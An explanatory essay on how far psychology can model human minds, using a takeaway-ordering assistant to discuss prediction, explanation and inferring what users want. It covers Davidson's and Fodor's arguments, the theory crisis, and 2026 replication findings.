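# How far the human mind can be modelled scientifically, and what that means for AI that has to understand people

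## What a model of the mind is for, and what AI needs from one

A scientific model of the mind is a set of claims about how people think, choose and act, precise enough that researchers can check them against what people do. Formal models of human decisions go back almost 300 years. Engineers now want such models because chatbots, shopping assistants and robots act for people, and to do so well they need some account of what those people will do and what they want. Psychology has many findings but few exact laws. The cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths (2021) write in *Cognitive science as a source of forward and inverse models* that when engineers ask them for the latest model of human behaviour, ready to plug into a control system, they have to answer that "no such model exists".

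An example shows what such a model would have to do. On Monday morning, a person asks an AI assistant to help them stop buying takeaway food. At eight on Friday evening, home late from work, the same person tells the assistant to order the usual curry.

The technology for this already exists. People in India can order meals from the delivery company Swiggy through ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini (Hindustan Times, *Users can now order meals from Swiggy directly via ChatGPT and Gemini*). The American company DoorDash is testing an assistant that takes orders by text message and can remember a customer's restaurant, dish and customizations, such as leaving out cilantro (Digital Trends, *DoorDash will soon let you order food by text*). Few people order through other companies' assistants so far. DoorDash averaged three million deliveries a day in 2025 but has had only a few hundred orders in total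 from outside AI agents, according to the German trade site etailment (*DoorDash*, 2026).

### Predicting, explaining, and finding out what someone wants

Suppose the person has ordered curry on nine of the last ten Fridays. The assistant can forecast another curry and will usually be right, even without an explanation for the choice. *Description, prediction and causation*, a methods paper on research into child development, defines prediction in the strict sense as requiring that the predictors come before the outcome in time and that the researcher check the model on cases not used to build it. By that standard, an assistant that only fits a model to last year's orders has not yet made a prediction.

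Explaining the order means identifying what caused it. The fridge may be empty by Friday, the curry may be a reward for getting through the week, or the delivery app may send a discount code at half past seven. All of these explanations fit the nine Fridays equally well, and their predictions differ only when somebody changes something. A grocery delivery on Thursday helps if the cause is an empty fridge, but the groceries go uneaten if the curry is a reward. An assistant that is supposed to help the person stop needs to know which explanation is right, and it may never be able to work that out from the order history alone.

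The statistician Galit Shmueli gave the standard account of this difference in *To Explain or to Predict?* (2011). In predictive modelling, the formula that links inputs to outcome captures an association, and the modeller often builds it from the data. In explanatory modelling, the researcher looks backwards and uses the formula to test existing hypotheses. *Putting Psychology to the Test* places the overwhelming majority of psychology's scientific practice in the explanatory tradition, where researchers favour a model if they can understand it and it reproduces the right pattern of effects. A developer who consults that literature about the Friday curry will therefore find many reasons why people break resolutions, but much less about how often a given reason leads to a correct forecast for a new person.

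Prediction and explanation still support each other. *Prediction can be safely used as a proxy for explanation* (2022) summarises the case for testing explanations by their predictions: a model that predicts badly is more likely to have missed or distorted something in the process that produced the data. In its example from astronomy, Uranus and Neptune strayed from their predicted paths, which exposed a fault in the explanatory model. The inference from a true explanation to good predictions is weaker, because many other causes can also affect the outcome.

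Finding out what a person wants is a separate task from predicting or explaining what they do. An assistant that predicted both the Monday request and the Friday order, and could trace the causes of each, would still have to decide which to act on. Facts about the person can help. If the Monday request came out of a passing quarrel about money, it deserves less weight than if the person has made it every month for a year. But the person's wants may conflict, and a fuller list of them would not show which should come first.

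AI companies have begun to write down how their models should handle such conflicts. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic wrote and uses to train its Claude models, lists several things a model should attend to in the person it is helping. In the curry example, the immediate desire is dinner, and the final goal may be to save money or to eat better. The person also has background standards they wouldn't think to mention, such as no cilantro. They have a right to decide about their own dinner, and the model should also consider their long-term wellbeing, which the dinner may affect. These considerations can conflict, and Anthropic leaves the balance to the model's judgment.

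OpenAI has a more specific rule in the October 2026 version of its Model Spec, the public document in which it describes how it wants its models to behave. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz explains the rule with the example of a user who has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse. If that user later asks for a lava cake and acknowledges the earlier instruction, the model should order it, because a later instruction overrides an earlier one from the same person. If they don't mention the earlier instruction, the model should check first. Under this rule, the assistant would remind our customer of Monday and then order the curry if the customer insists. Mowshowitz accepts that as a valid option but thinks people should be able to make such commitments harder to undo.

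A forecast would not settle that disagreement, because both sides could agree that the customer will insist nineteen times in twenty and still differ on whether insisting should be enough. OpenAI's text limits how a model may use such forecasts. The model may consider how the user would respond to more information or more time to think, but it must not treat its guess about the user's eventual decision "as a decision the user has already made".

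### The basic terms

A *behavioural model* is a rule that predicts what a person will do from the situation and what the person wants and believes. For the curry, the rule might be that on a weekday after seven, with an empty fridge and a craving for something hot, this person orders with probability 0.8 unless they believe the restaurant is closed. The belief matters as much as the craving, since a person who wrongly thinks the restaurant is closed will not order. Ho and Griffiths call such a rule a forward model because it predicts actions from beliefs and goals. An inverse model infers beliefs and goals from actions. An assistant that sees the order and has to work out what the customer wants needs an inverse model, and building one usually requires a forward model.

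A *construct* is a psychological quantity, such as self-control, that researchers infer from people's answers or behaviour rather than observe directly. To test whether low self-control leads people to order takeaway, a psychologist must first choose how to measure self-control, perhaps with a questionnaire or a count of broken resolutions. The textbook *Loss Data Analytics* (2018) calls this step operationalizing the construct. The two measures may rank the same people differently, in which case a finding about self-control depends on which one the psychologist chose.

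A *preference* is a person's ranking of options, in this case curry above home cooking or the reverse. The customer seems to hold one ranking on Monday and the other on Friday. Whether people have such rankings before anyone asks, or form them when asked, is an empirical question. An *intention* is a commitment to act in a certain way, and it can conflict with a preference. The customer may prefer curry and still intend to cook.

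Economists represent preferences with a *utility function*, which gives each outcome a number for how much the person wants it. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility theory defines the rational choice as the option with the highest total after multiplying each outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. Suppose a hot curry is worth 10, a cold one is worth 0, and one delivery in ten arrives cold. Ordering is then worth 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9. If a home-cooked meal is certain to be worth 7, the person orders. If the person also counts the expense and the broken resolution as a loss of 4, the value of ordering falls to 5 and the person cooks. The Monday self and the Friday self may differ only in whether they count that loss.

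In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical feedback, a *reward function* plays the role of a utility function. It often assigns numbers to individual actions or situations along the way. A *policy* specifies what an agent does in every situation. A policy for dinner might include curry on Fridays after seven, pasta on other nights, and a sandwich when the restaurant is closed.

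A person's policy and reward function are easy to confuse, and confusing them is a serious mistake for an assistant. The policy describes what the person does, while the reward function describes how much they want the results. A customer who orders curry every Friday may value it at plus 3 and be choosing well, or may value it at minus 2 and be giving in to habit. The orders are the same in both cases, so inferring what the customer wants from them requires an assumption about how well the customer chooses.

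### Correlation and variance explained

Psychologists report much of their evidence as correlations. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line when plotted against each other. At 1 or −1, you can calculate one quantity exactly from the other. At 0, a straight-line forecast is no better than guessing the average. The square of the correlation is the *variance explained*, the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6 per cent of the variance (0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625), and a correlation of 0.10 explains 1 per cent.

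A correlation of −0.25 improves predictions about individuals only slightly. Suppose the customers of a curry delivery service order eight times a month on average, with a standard deviation of four, which is roughly the typical distance from the average. Suppose also that scores on a self-control questionnaire correlate with orders at −0.25. Someone who guesses eight for every customer will typically miss by about four orders. Someone who knows the scores can do better. For a customer one standard deviation above average in self-control, the best guess drops by 0.25 × 4 = 1, to seven orders. Knowing the scores reduces the variance from 4² = 16 to 16 × (1 − 0.0625) = 15, so the typical miss falls from about 4 orders to √15, or about 3.87.

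| Size of correlation | Variance explained | Typical miss, in orders a month |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.00 |
| 0.10 | 1% | 3.98 |
| 0.25 | 6% | 3.87 |
| 0.50 | 25% | 3.46 |
| 0.90 | 81% | 1.74 |

A real correlation of 0.25 may be very useful to the delivery company for planning, even though it is almost useless to an assistant that has to predict what one customer will do on Friday. The company should expect about 700,000 orders a month from 100,000 customers one standard deviation above average in self-control, and about 900,000 from 100,000 customers one standard deviation below. Errors in predicting individual customers largely cancel in these totals.

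The word "explained" is also misleading, because variance explained measures how well a model predicts, and a good predictor need not be a cause. The number of takeaway menus on a person's fridge might account for a large share of the variance in orders, but throwing the menus away might change nothing. And 100 per cent is often the wrong target, because the same person's orders vary from month to month for reasons that no questionnaire could pick up. It is fairer to compare a model with the best score anyone could reach on that measure.

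### Models of people already inside AI systems

Many AI systems contain a behavioural model of people, though often nobody set out to write a psychological theory. Chatbot developers collect human ratings of answers and train their systems to produce answers that raters would score highly, which requires predicting, explicitly or not, how a rater will judge. Raters may also follow written guidelines, which is how OpenAI intended them to use the document it published in *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024). A high rating can therefore reflect the company's instructions as well as the rater's own preferences.

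Recommenders, the programs that choose which videos, posts or restaurants to show someone, learn from clicks and purchases. They model a person by predicting the next click. DoorDash's assistant makes recommendations from past orders (Fortune, 2026) and can message customers about their usual coffee if they opt in. The company says that grocery baskets built with the assistant are worth nearly 50 per cent more. That figure would be the same whether the assistant had reminded people of things they needed or talked them into buying things they did not. Anthropic raises the more general concern that applications companies optimise for engagement can fail their users' long-term interests.

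Researchers and firms also use language models to simulate survey respondents, which makes the model of a person the product itself.

These systems mostly learn to predict responses, such as ratings, clicks or survey answers. The companies' stated ambitions go further. OpenAI now makes faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its Model Spec, and wants its models to understand what people intend and value instead of following instructions literally, as CNA reported in *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*. In one example from the document, a user is comparing job offers. The model may use priorities the user mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it makes those assumptions visible and lets the user correct them, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). This is a modest use of an inverse model. OpenAI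 says its models do not yet fully live up to the document.

The ambition to make computers understand what people mean is old. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recalls an early computer command called DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", which guessed what the user had meant to type after an error. It worked surprisingly often. A request like "Help me stop buying takeaway" is harder to interpret than a mistyped command. It has many plausible readings rather than a few, and the customer may not know for months which was right, whereas a user can tell at once whether a typing error was corrected properly. Mitchell adds two further obstacles: people act against their own values, and those values change over a lifetime.

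### What exact laws would add

Psychology has traditionally searched for general laws, and *Prediction and Explanation in a Postmodern World* describes the end of that search as a comprehensive ability to predict and explain mental states and behaviour. An assistant with such laws could predict on Monday what a customer would do on Friday, and identify which change to the week would prevent it. It would also know every desire the customer had on both days, but it is less clear whether it would know which desire to serve.

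A flatmate who hears the Monday resolution and sees the Friday order can often tell whether to say something, without knowing any laws of behaviour. Ho and Griffiths find this encouraging and suggest that engineers study how people read one another. An assistant, though, has no human mind to reason from and may serve millions of strangers. People also adapt to the systems they use, which Ho and Griffiths count among the hardest parts of the problem. A customer who learns that the assistant will bring up the resolution may start phoning the restaurant instead, and the order history that the assistant relies on will then make it look as if the customer kept the resolution.

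So we need to use the evidence to judge whether the lack of exact psychological laws stops AI from understanding people, or only from understanding them in certain ways. The answer may differ between tasks. With enough data from past Fridays, a program might predict very well that a customer will order curry, yet have no usable explanation of why. Even if it could do both, it might be unable to tell from behaviour alone whether the customer would rather have been stopped from ordering it.

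## Arguments that psychology cannot have exact laws

Psychology is a young science, and it may lack exact laws only because researchers have not found them yet. Some philosophers think the search is hopeless, because beliefs and desires are the wrong kind of thing to appear in an exact law. Many psychologists who worry about the state of their theories instead blame practical difficulties, such as poor measurement. Better measurement might one day give an AI assistant exact laws for understanding people if the difficulties are practical, but no amount of data will provide such laws if the philosophers are right.

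### Davidson's argument from rationality

The philosopher Donald Davidson gave the best-known argument that exact psychological laws are impossible in *Mental Events* (1970). By exact he meant strict laws, which include every condition that could prevent the effect. A strict law can still be probabilistic, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Anomalous Monism* explains. If a strict law gave a customer a 0.8 chance of ordering curry on a given evening, nothing further about the customer or the evening could explain why they cook instead one time in five. If an ordinary rule of thumb gave the same probability, a burst pipe or a visit from an old friend could explain why it failed.

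Davidson starts from three claims that seem to conflict. Mental and physical events cause one another, as when an approaching ship causes a sailor to believe that a ship is approaching. Wherever one event causes another, some strict law covers the pair. Yet no strict law lets anyone predict or explain a mental event. Davidson reconciles them by pointing out that a law applies to an event only under a particular description. The customer's decision to order curry is also an event in a brain, and physics may have a strict law for it under that description, but no strict law covers it under the description "deciding to order curry". Davidson concludes that someone who knew the entire physical history of the world might still be unable to predict a single decision, described as a decision.

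Davidson's argument that there are no strict laws about beliefs and desires begins with the failure to define them in terms of behaviour. Suppose we define believing that there is life on Mars as answering "yes" when someone asks. That works only if the person understands English, means to answer, and takes the sounds as a question. Each condition we add to fix the definition is itself mental. Similarly, opening the delivery app is a sign of wanting curry only if the customer believes that the app will bring some and isn't just checking a price for a friend.

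We therefore have to attribute beliefs and desires as a whole, and Davidson argues that we can do this only by assuming that the person is broadly rational. He compares this to measuring length. If one stick is longer than a second, and the second is longer than a third, the first must be longer than the third. Someone who gave up this rule would no longer be measuring length. Likewise, an observer who found no coherent pattern in a person's attitudes would have no grounds for attributing beliefs to them. People can make mistakes and act foolishly, but only if most of what they think and do makes sense.

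Physics has no counterpart to this assumption of rationality. Suppose a neuroscientist has linked a brain state to a customer's belief that the restaurant is open. If a later remark made it more reasonable to think the customer had believed something else all along, the neuroscientist would have to revise the attributed belief but not the record of the brain state. A strict law would permanently tie that brain state to that belief, and Davidson thinks anyone who insisted on such a law would no longer be talking about belief.

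Laws that mention only mental states cannot be exact, because too many things outside the mind affect it. A blow to the head, for example, can interrupt any train of thought.

Davidson admitted that these arguments are not a proof, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes several gaps. He later accepted that all systems of measurement depend on many connected assumptions, so holism alone does not separate psychology from physics. Complexity does not separate them either, since a complete list of what can stop a struck match from lighting would also be enormous. The argument therefore depends mostly on rationality, and commentators disagree about how a standard for interpreting people could rule out a law about what they actually do. The argument gives a reason to doubt that anyone will find strict laws of belief and desire, but it does not show that none exist.

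Even if Davidson's argument succeeded completely, it would do little to undermine prediction. Davidson thinks we rely every day on rough generalisations about people, including probabilistic ones, so an assistant that correctly predicted a customer's behaviour on nineteen Fridays in twenty would be consistent with his argument. The argument matters more for finding out what a person wants. Davidson expected that several accounts of someone's beliefs and desires might fit the evidence about equally well, and that his standard of making sense of the person might not decide between them. A customer who keeps breaking a resolution may sincerely want to stop and keep giving in, or may never have cared much about the resolution, and there may be no further fact that settles which.

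### Laws that hold other things being equal

Most sciences work without strict laws. In *Special Sciences*, the philosopher Jerry Fodor (1974) held that the laws of the special sciences, meaning those other than basic physics, typically have exceptions. One example is Gresham's law, the economic principle that bad money drives out good. People have paid each other with strings of wampum, dollar bills and signed cheques. Every payment is a physical event, but a physical description covering them all would be a long list of unrelated things. Gresham's law can still be true and useful.

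Fodor expected psychology to stand in the same relation to neurology. Nervous systems may produce the same psychological result in many ways, and a machine might fit a psychological description without any neurons. If one law covers such varied physical states, we should expect some of them to fail to produce the usual effect.

Fodor and Davidson agree that psychology will not reduce to physics, and both accept laws that hold "other things being equal". But Davidson traces the exceptions to the special role of rationality, whereas Fodor puts psychology in the same position as economics or geology. The Gifford Archives, a collection of public lectures, illustrate Fodor's view with rock strata. Geologists may have a law that, other things being equal, rocks of one stratum lie below rocks of another. If a fold in the earth's crust has turned the layers over, geologists keep the law and explain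 the fold.

A law hedged with "other things being equal" may be impossible to refute. Take the claim that, other things being equal, people who want curry and believe the app will bring it place an order. Customers who dread the bill, forget what they were doing or have a stroke are exceptions, and nobody could list every exception. If "other things being equal" just means "unless something prevents it", the claim is empty. Earman and Roberts (1999), in *Ceteris Paribus, There Is No Problem of Provisos*, conclude that philosophers should stop trying to specify when a hedged law is true, and that the remaining problem is scientific.

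The philosopher James Woodward's *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* offers a more practical standard. A generalisation can explain something if it would still hold under a relevant range of changes, and it can meet that standard to varying degrees. The rule "curry on Fridays" may still hold if the menu changes, but not if a flatmate who cooks moves in. An assistant that knows under which changes its rule would hold can give useful advice, even if the rule has exceptions.

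### Theories that fade away

When a psychological generalisation fails, researchers often cannot say what interfered, whereas geologists can usually find out what overturned their strata. The psychologist Paul Meehl thought this was one reason psychology made so little progress. In papers from 1978 and 1990, he complained that its theories come and go without anyone refuting or establishing them. *The Theory Crisis in Psychology* (Eronen and Bringmann, 2021) repeats two of his examples. Psychologists were enthusiastic about theories of "level of aspiration" in the 1930s and "risky shift" in the 1960s, and have since largely forgotten both.

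Eronen and Bringmann think that little has changed. They mention a handbook that lists 83 theories of behaviour change, and assume that none has been universally accepted or decisively refuted. A developer building an assistant on the science of breaking habits would have to choose among them.

One problem is that many of these theories are too vague to be proved wrong. Meehl also distrusted the usual way of testing them, in which a researcher predicts only the direction of an effect and checks whether the result differs from zero. He argued that in much psychological data nearly everything correlates a little with nearly everything else, which he called the "crud factor". Income, schooling, health and temperament affect most of what people do, so two measures can correlate for reasons unrelated to the theory.

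Suppose the background correlation between self-control scores and takeaway orders is −0.05, which explains 0.25% of the variance. With 10,000 participants, the standard error of the correlation is about 0.01, so the result will almost certainly be statistically significant. A worthless theory whose predicted direction was chosen by a coin toss would therefore pass the test about half the time. Larger samples make this worse, because even smaller background correlations become significant. A theory that predicted a correlation between −0.30 and −0.35 would be much more likely to fail, and we would learn more if it passed.

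### Why good theories are hard to build

Eronen and Bringmann think psychology has a shortage of good theories because the subject itself is difficult, not because of laziness or poor training. They identify three obstacles.

Psychologists have few robust phenomena for their theories to explain. Astronomers knew the movements of the planets from centuries of observation, and any new theory had to fit them all. Ptolemy's system, with the earth at the centre, lasted so long partly because it was very hard to find another that fitted as well. The theory of ego depletion, which treats self-control as a limited resource that people use up, had no such firm basis. It predicts that someone who has just resisted a plate of cookies will give up sooner on a difficult puzzle. Hundreds of studies seemed to support the theory, but when many laboratories ran the same test to a plan they had registered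 in advance, the average effect was only 0.04 of a standard deviation. Even if the effect is real, lower motivation and shifts in attention could explain it as well as an exhausted resource could. Ego depletion would have been a natural explanation for ordering curry at the end of a hard week, but a developer who relied on it would have had very little evidence for it.

Many psychological constructs are also doubtful. Two people can both be diagnosed with major depressive disorder without sharing any symptoms, and the questionnaires for measuring it often have little content in common. Researchers usually report whether a measure gives consistent results, which is easy to calculate, but they report much less often whether it measures what they intended.

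Other sciences also started with rough concepts. Physicists introduced the electron in the 1890s as a unit of electric charge, and experiments gradually showed that it was a particle with a known charge and spin. Psychologists have refined the concept of memory in a similar way. Hermann Ebbinghaus studied it in the 1880s as a single thing, and later researchers separated memory for events from memory for facts, and both from memory for skills. Depression is harder to redefine because doctors use the diagnosis to treat patients and insurers use it to decide whom to cover.

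The remaining obstacle is that researchers cannot change one mental state at a time. In a drug trial, they can give one group a pill and the other an identical pill without the drug. But they cannot make a person feel a loss of control without also affecting their anxiety, attention or motivation. In the cookie experiment, resisting cookies may use up self-control, but it may also annoy people, which could itself make them give up on the puzzles. Eronen and Bringmann call such interventions "fat-handed", as if the experimenter were trying to press one key and hit several.

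They exempt experiments that vary something outside the mind, such as a drug, a picture or a lesson. This exemption is important for AI because developers can run such experiments on their users. The developer of the takeaway assistant could send a reminder on Friday evening to half its users, chosen at random, and compare how many in each half cook. The developer would learn whether the reminder works without knowing whether it strengthens people's resolve or just makes them feel guilty. But the developer would learn little about how a reworded reminder would perform, because the new wording might still make people feel guilty without strengthening their resolve.

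Eronen and Bringmann regard these obstacles as reasons for patience. They quote Meehl's remark that Crick and Watson could not have worked out the structure of DNA before chemists had methods precise enough to show that two of its components always occur in equal amounts. They also point out that some psychological phenomena are robust and useful without an agreed theory. For example, people tend to prefer things they have seen before, and a company can use this without knowing why it happens.

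### The dispute over formal models

Many psychologists who accept that there is a theory crisis want their colleagues to write theories as equations or computer programs. In *Addressing the theory crisis in psychology*, Oberauer and Lewandowsky (2019) blame the weak logical link between theories and the experiments meant to test them. They write that in much research a theory only suggests where to look for an effect, so failing to find the effect does not count against the theory. A proper test requires a theory that strongly implies the prediction, and they think the best way to achieve this is to express the theory as a computational model.

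In *Lack of Theory Building and Testing Impedes Progress*, the psychologist Eiko Fried (2021) argues that even a verbal claim as simple as "x relates to y" allows many different formulas, which can make drastically different predictions. Self-control might reduce takeaway orders steadily, or make no difference until someone has a great deal of it. Both fit the sentence "people with more self-control order less", but they give different predictions about whether a small improvement would help a particular customer. Borsboom and colleagues (2021) include a formal model among the necessary steps in constructing a theory. They argue that when theories are weak, researchers cannot work out the conditions under which an intervention should succeed.

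In *Psychology's Theory Crisis, and why formal modelling cannot solve it*, Oude Maatman (2025) argues that formal modelling deals with only part of the problem. When a prediction succeeds, other theories may have predicted the same thing. A formal model helps here because few theories will predict the same precise number. But when a prediction fails, the theory may still be true and an assumption behind the test may be false, and writing the theory as an equation does not check those assumptions. For example, the questionnaire may not have measured self-control, or the researcher may have offered chocolate as a reward to people who dislike it.

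A precise prediction about the hormone cortisol cannot count for or against a theory of stress until researchers decide what they mean by stress. Cortisol may measure stress directly if stress is a state of the body, but it is at best an indirect sign if stress is an experience. Oude Maatman adds that a risky prediction need not be mathematical, and gives the double helix structure of DNA as an example. Formal models may even make theories harder to test, since precise predictions need precise instruments, and researchers who lack them can blame the instrument for every failed prediction.

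A simulation by Fried, who favours formal theories, shows that a model can fit data well and still be wrong about what caused them. Fried generated data for 10,000 imaginary participants from a network in which the variables affected one another. A model with a single hidden cause behind all the variables fitted the data very well. A network model also fitted data generated from a single hidden cause. Similarly, a patient's worry, insomnia and tiredness might cause one another or might all result from an underlying depression, and both models would fit about equally well. A doctor would want to know which is true, because treating the insomnia would relieve the tiredness only if the insomnia causes the tiredness.

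The two sides disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Oude Maatman thinks formal models are valuable tools, and Borsboom and colleagues accept that such models may not suit every area of psychology. Oude Maatman seems right that concepts and measures should come first, because an equation for self-control is of limited use to researchers who cannot yet agree on what self-control is or how to measure it.

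### Where psychology already has equations

Some areas of psychology got past this stage long ago. Fried names cognitive and mathematical psychology as exceptions to the general weakness of theories. Weber's law, a standard result in psychophysics (the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli), is that the smallest change a person can notice is roughly a constant fraction of the starting amount. Someone who can just tell 100 grams from 102 grams will need a difference of about 20 grams when starting from one kilogram.

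Models of response times are more ambitious, because they predict how often people are right and how long they take. Suppose a participant has to judge whether a cloud of dots is drifting left or right. In the diffusion model, noisy evidence accumulates until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the participant then gives the matching answer. Let *v* be the average rate at which evidence favours the correct answer and *a* the distance between the thresholds. If the process starts halfway between them and the noise has a standard size of 1, the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(−*va*)), and the average decision time is (*a*/2*v*) × tanh(*va*/2). With *v* fixed at 1, the model gives these results:

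| Distance between thresholds | Correct answers | Average decision time, in seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.23 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 3 | 95% | 1.36 |

A cautious participant sets the thresholds further apart, and so answers more slowly but makes fewer mistakes. The researcher can test this by asking people to hurry. If they become faster and less accurate as the formulas predict, a single change in *a*, the distance between the thresholds, should account for both effects.

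Choices in these perception experiments are easier to predict than a takeaway order, mainly because the instructions give every participant the same goal. Beliefs and desires still matter, since a participant who wants to go home may press buttons at random, but the experimenter has tried to keep them constant. The experimenter can also measure the stimulus, in grams or in the percentage of dots that move together, and change it at will. There are only two possible answers, and each participant can give hundreds of them in an afternoon. By contrast, an assistant predicting a customer's Friday takeaway order doesn't know the customer's goal, sees only one decision a week, and has no unit for how tiring the week was.

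These successes show that psychologists can make precise predictions about people when the task is narrow enough. They do not refute Davidson, because his argument covers beliefs and desires but not sensations such as pains and tickles. The laws are also not strict, since Weber's law, for example, breaks down for very faint stimuli.

### From complex minds to impossible machines

Landgrebe and Smith reach the most pessimistic conclusion in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2023). They argue that the human mind cannot be modelled mathematically and that human-level AI is therefore impossible, in the way that a perpetual motion machine is. They make the same claim about the general intelligence of a crow.

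Landgrebe and Smith argue that to build an AI with general intelligence comparable to ours, engineers would have to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software. This would require a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves, which they say is impossible for a complex system such as the brain. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but think that the mathematics needed to apply those laws to it does not exist and never will.

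They add that people act in endlessly changing surroundings. In 1951 the psychologist Roger Barker and colleagues published a record, some 450 pages long, of what a seven-year-old boy in a small Kansas town did in one day and where he did it. Software that emulated human mental activity would have to cope with all the surroundings in which that activity can happen.

Even if they are right that nobody will ever write down adequate equations for a human mind, a machine might still be able to do what a mind does. Developers of a language model train a neural network on a huge number of examples, adjusting its internal numbers until its output fits, without writing equations for how a speaker thinks. Researchers have used the same approach to predict choices between gambles without first stating a law of choice.

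Landgrebe and Smith reply that a trained network is an implicit mathematical model and that the same limits apply to it. But this makes their central premise, that no adequate model of the mind is possible, much harder to defend. If a "model" is a theory that a scientist can write down, the premise may well be true, but a machine doesn't need such a model. If the word also covers whatever a network learns from examples, the premise becomes a claim about how well such networks can perform, which we can check by testing them.

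The argument also assumes that matching a system's abilities requires predicting its behaviour. No forecaster can predict whether it will rain in Delhi at noon six weeks from now, yet a computer simulation can produce realistic monsoon weather. Likewise, a program can hold a sensible conversation without predicting what any particular person would have said. Landgrebe and Smith themselves discuss AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that outplayed people at the board game Go without its developers having to emulate a player's brain. They argue that Go is a closed world with fixed rules, and that success there does not carry over to open-ended activities.

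They chose conversation as a decisive case because it is open-ended. They treat language as a necessary condition for general intelligence, and one section of the book argues that conversation machines are "doomed to fail". Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini now converse fluently on almost any subject, so any version of the premise that ruled this out was false.

Landgrebe and Smith make a stronger argument about training data, which is that developers cannot collect a representative sample of human dialogue. A weaker form of this argument holds for behaviour in general, because a program that learns from what people did last year may go wrong when their circumstances change. For example, an assistant may predict a customer's Friday food order very well until the customer loses a job or moves in with someone who cooks. New orders will eventually correct the forecast, but it will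 be wrong for a few weeks first.

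## How often published findings hold up when tested again

Even without exact laws, a developer can build an assistant on individual findings, such as a published claim that people with less self-control order more takeaway. The claim is useful only if it also holds for new customers. In April 2026, researchers published the results of SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), a large programme that tested how often social science findings hold up. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency paid for it, and 865 researchers took part. Adam Russell, who had the idea while working at the agency, wanted a kind of credit score for scientific claims, according to The New York Times (2026).

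### How SCORE chose and checked claims

Suppose a psychologist surveys 200 customers and reports that those with less self-control order more takeaway. A second researcher could test the claim's *reproducibility* by repeating the same analysis on the same answers to see whether the published number comes out again. Analysing those answers in another reasonable way, such as by counting money spent instead of orders, tests *robustness*. Surveying new customers tests *replicability*. SCORE used the three terms in these senses, as the Center for Open Science explains in *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026).

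The organisers drew a random sample of 3,900 papers from 62 journals, covering the years 2009 to 2018 and fields from criminology to psychology. They narrowed it to 1,500 papers eligible for replication. An eligible claim had to be a positive result based on numerical data about people. The final selection was not random, because a study could be repeated only if the organisers found a team with the skills, money and time to do it. Teams started work on 198 papers and finished 164. Psychology made up 24 per cent of the original sample but 35 per cent of the finished replications.

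Reproducibility, which means getting the same result by repeating the original analysis on the same data, should be the easiest test to pass because it needs no new participants. In *Investigating the reproducibility of the social and behavioural sciences*, Miske, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) found data available for only 144 of 600 papers, so most could not be tested. Researchers tested 143 and got approximately the published result for 74 per cent and precisely the published result for 54 per cent. The precise figure was 77 per cent when the original team had shared both data and code, but 11 per cent when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

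### What other analysts found in the same data

In *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences*, Aczel, Szaszi, Clelland and colleagues (2026) tested robustness by recruiting 457 analysts to re-examine 100 studies, with at least five analysts on each. For each study, the analysts received the data, the original paper and one claim to test in whatever way they thought best.

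Only 34 per cent of the reanalyses found an effect within 0.05 standard deviations of the original. This is a strict standard, allowing a difference of only a fifth of an order if customers' monthly orders have a standard deviation of four, as in the earlier example. When the tolerance was widened to 0.2 standard deviations, 57 per cent matched.

The analysts agreed much more about conclusions. In 74 per cent of the reanalyses they reached the same conclusion as the original paper, in 24 per cent they found no effect or could not tell, and in 2 per cent they found the opposite effect. But analysts who reach the same conclusion can still disagree about the size of an effect. For example, two analysts can agree that self-control reduces takeaway orders while one estimates the reduction at one order a month and the other at half an order. That difference may not matter to a psychologist testing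 whether the effect exists, but it matters to an assistant forecasting orders.

All the analysts reached the same conclusion as the original paper in only 34 of the 100 studies. The share was 47 per cent for experiments and 27 per cent for studies that only observed people, perhaps because an experiment leaves fewer choices to the analyst. Analysts who rated themselves as more expert were no closer to the original results. In psychology, Aczel and colleagues report that 82 per cent of reanalyses reached the original conclusion, with unanimous agreement in seven of 17 studies.

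These figures may somewhat overstate how well findings hold up, since Aczel and colleagues left out studies whose data they could not get or whose results had already failed to reproduce. The analysts had also seen how the original team analysed the data, and some may have used a similar approach as a result.

### What happened with new data

In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report new tests of 274 claims from 164 papers. They collected new data for about 60 per cent of the papers and tested the rest on existing data that the original authors had not used. Reviewers checked each plan in advance. The samples were large enough that a typical replication had a 99.6 per cent chance of detecting an effect of the published size.

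The most common criterion for replication is a statistically significant result in the original direction, and 49.3 per cent of papers met it. That figure gives each paper equal weight, so a paper counts as two-thirds of a success if two of its three claims replicated. Counting every claim separately gives 55.1 per cent. In nearly 10 per cent of papers, the new result was significant in the opposite direction.

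In psychology, 49.0 per cent of the 58 papers tested held up. An earlier project, also led by Brian Nosek of the Center for Open Science, matched the original results in 39 per cent of 100 psychology papers, according to The New York Times. The difference may be chance, because with only 58 papers the newer figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points either way. SCORE also found no clear differences between disciplines.

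The median effect also shrank, from a correlation of 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications, and in psychology from 0.29 to 0.11. Overall, the variance explained fell from about 6 per cent to about 1 per cent, so a questionnaire that was already little help in predicting one customer's orders becomes almost no help.

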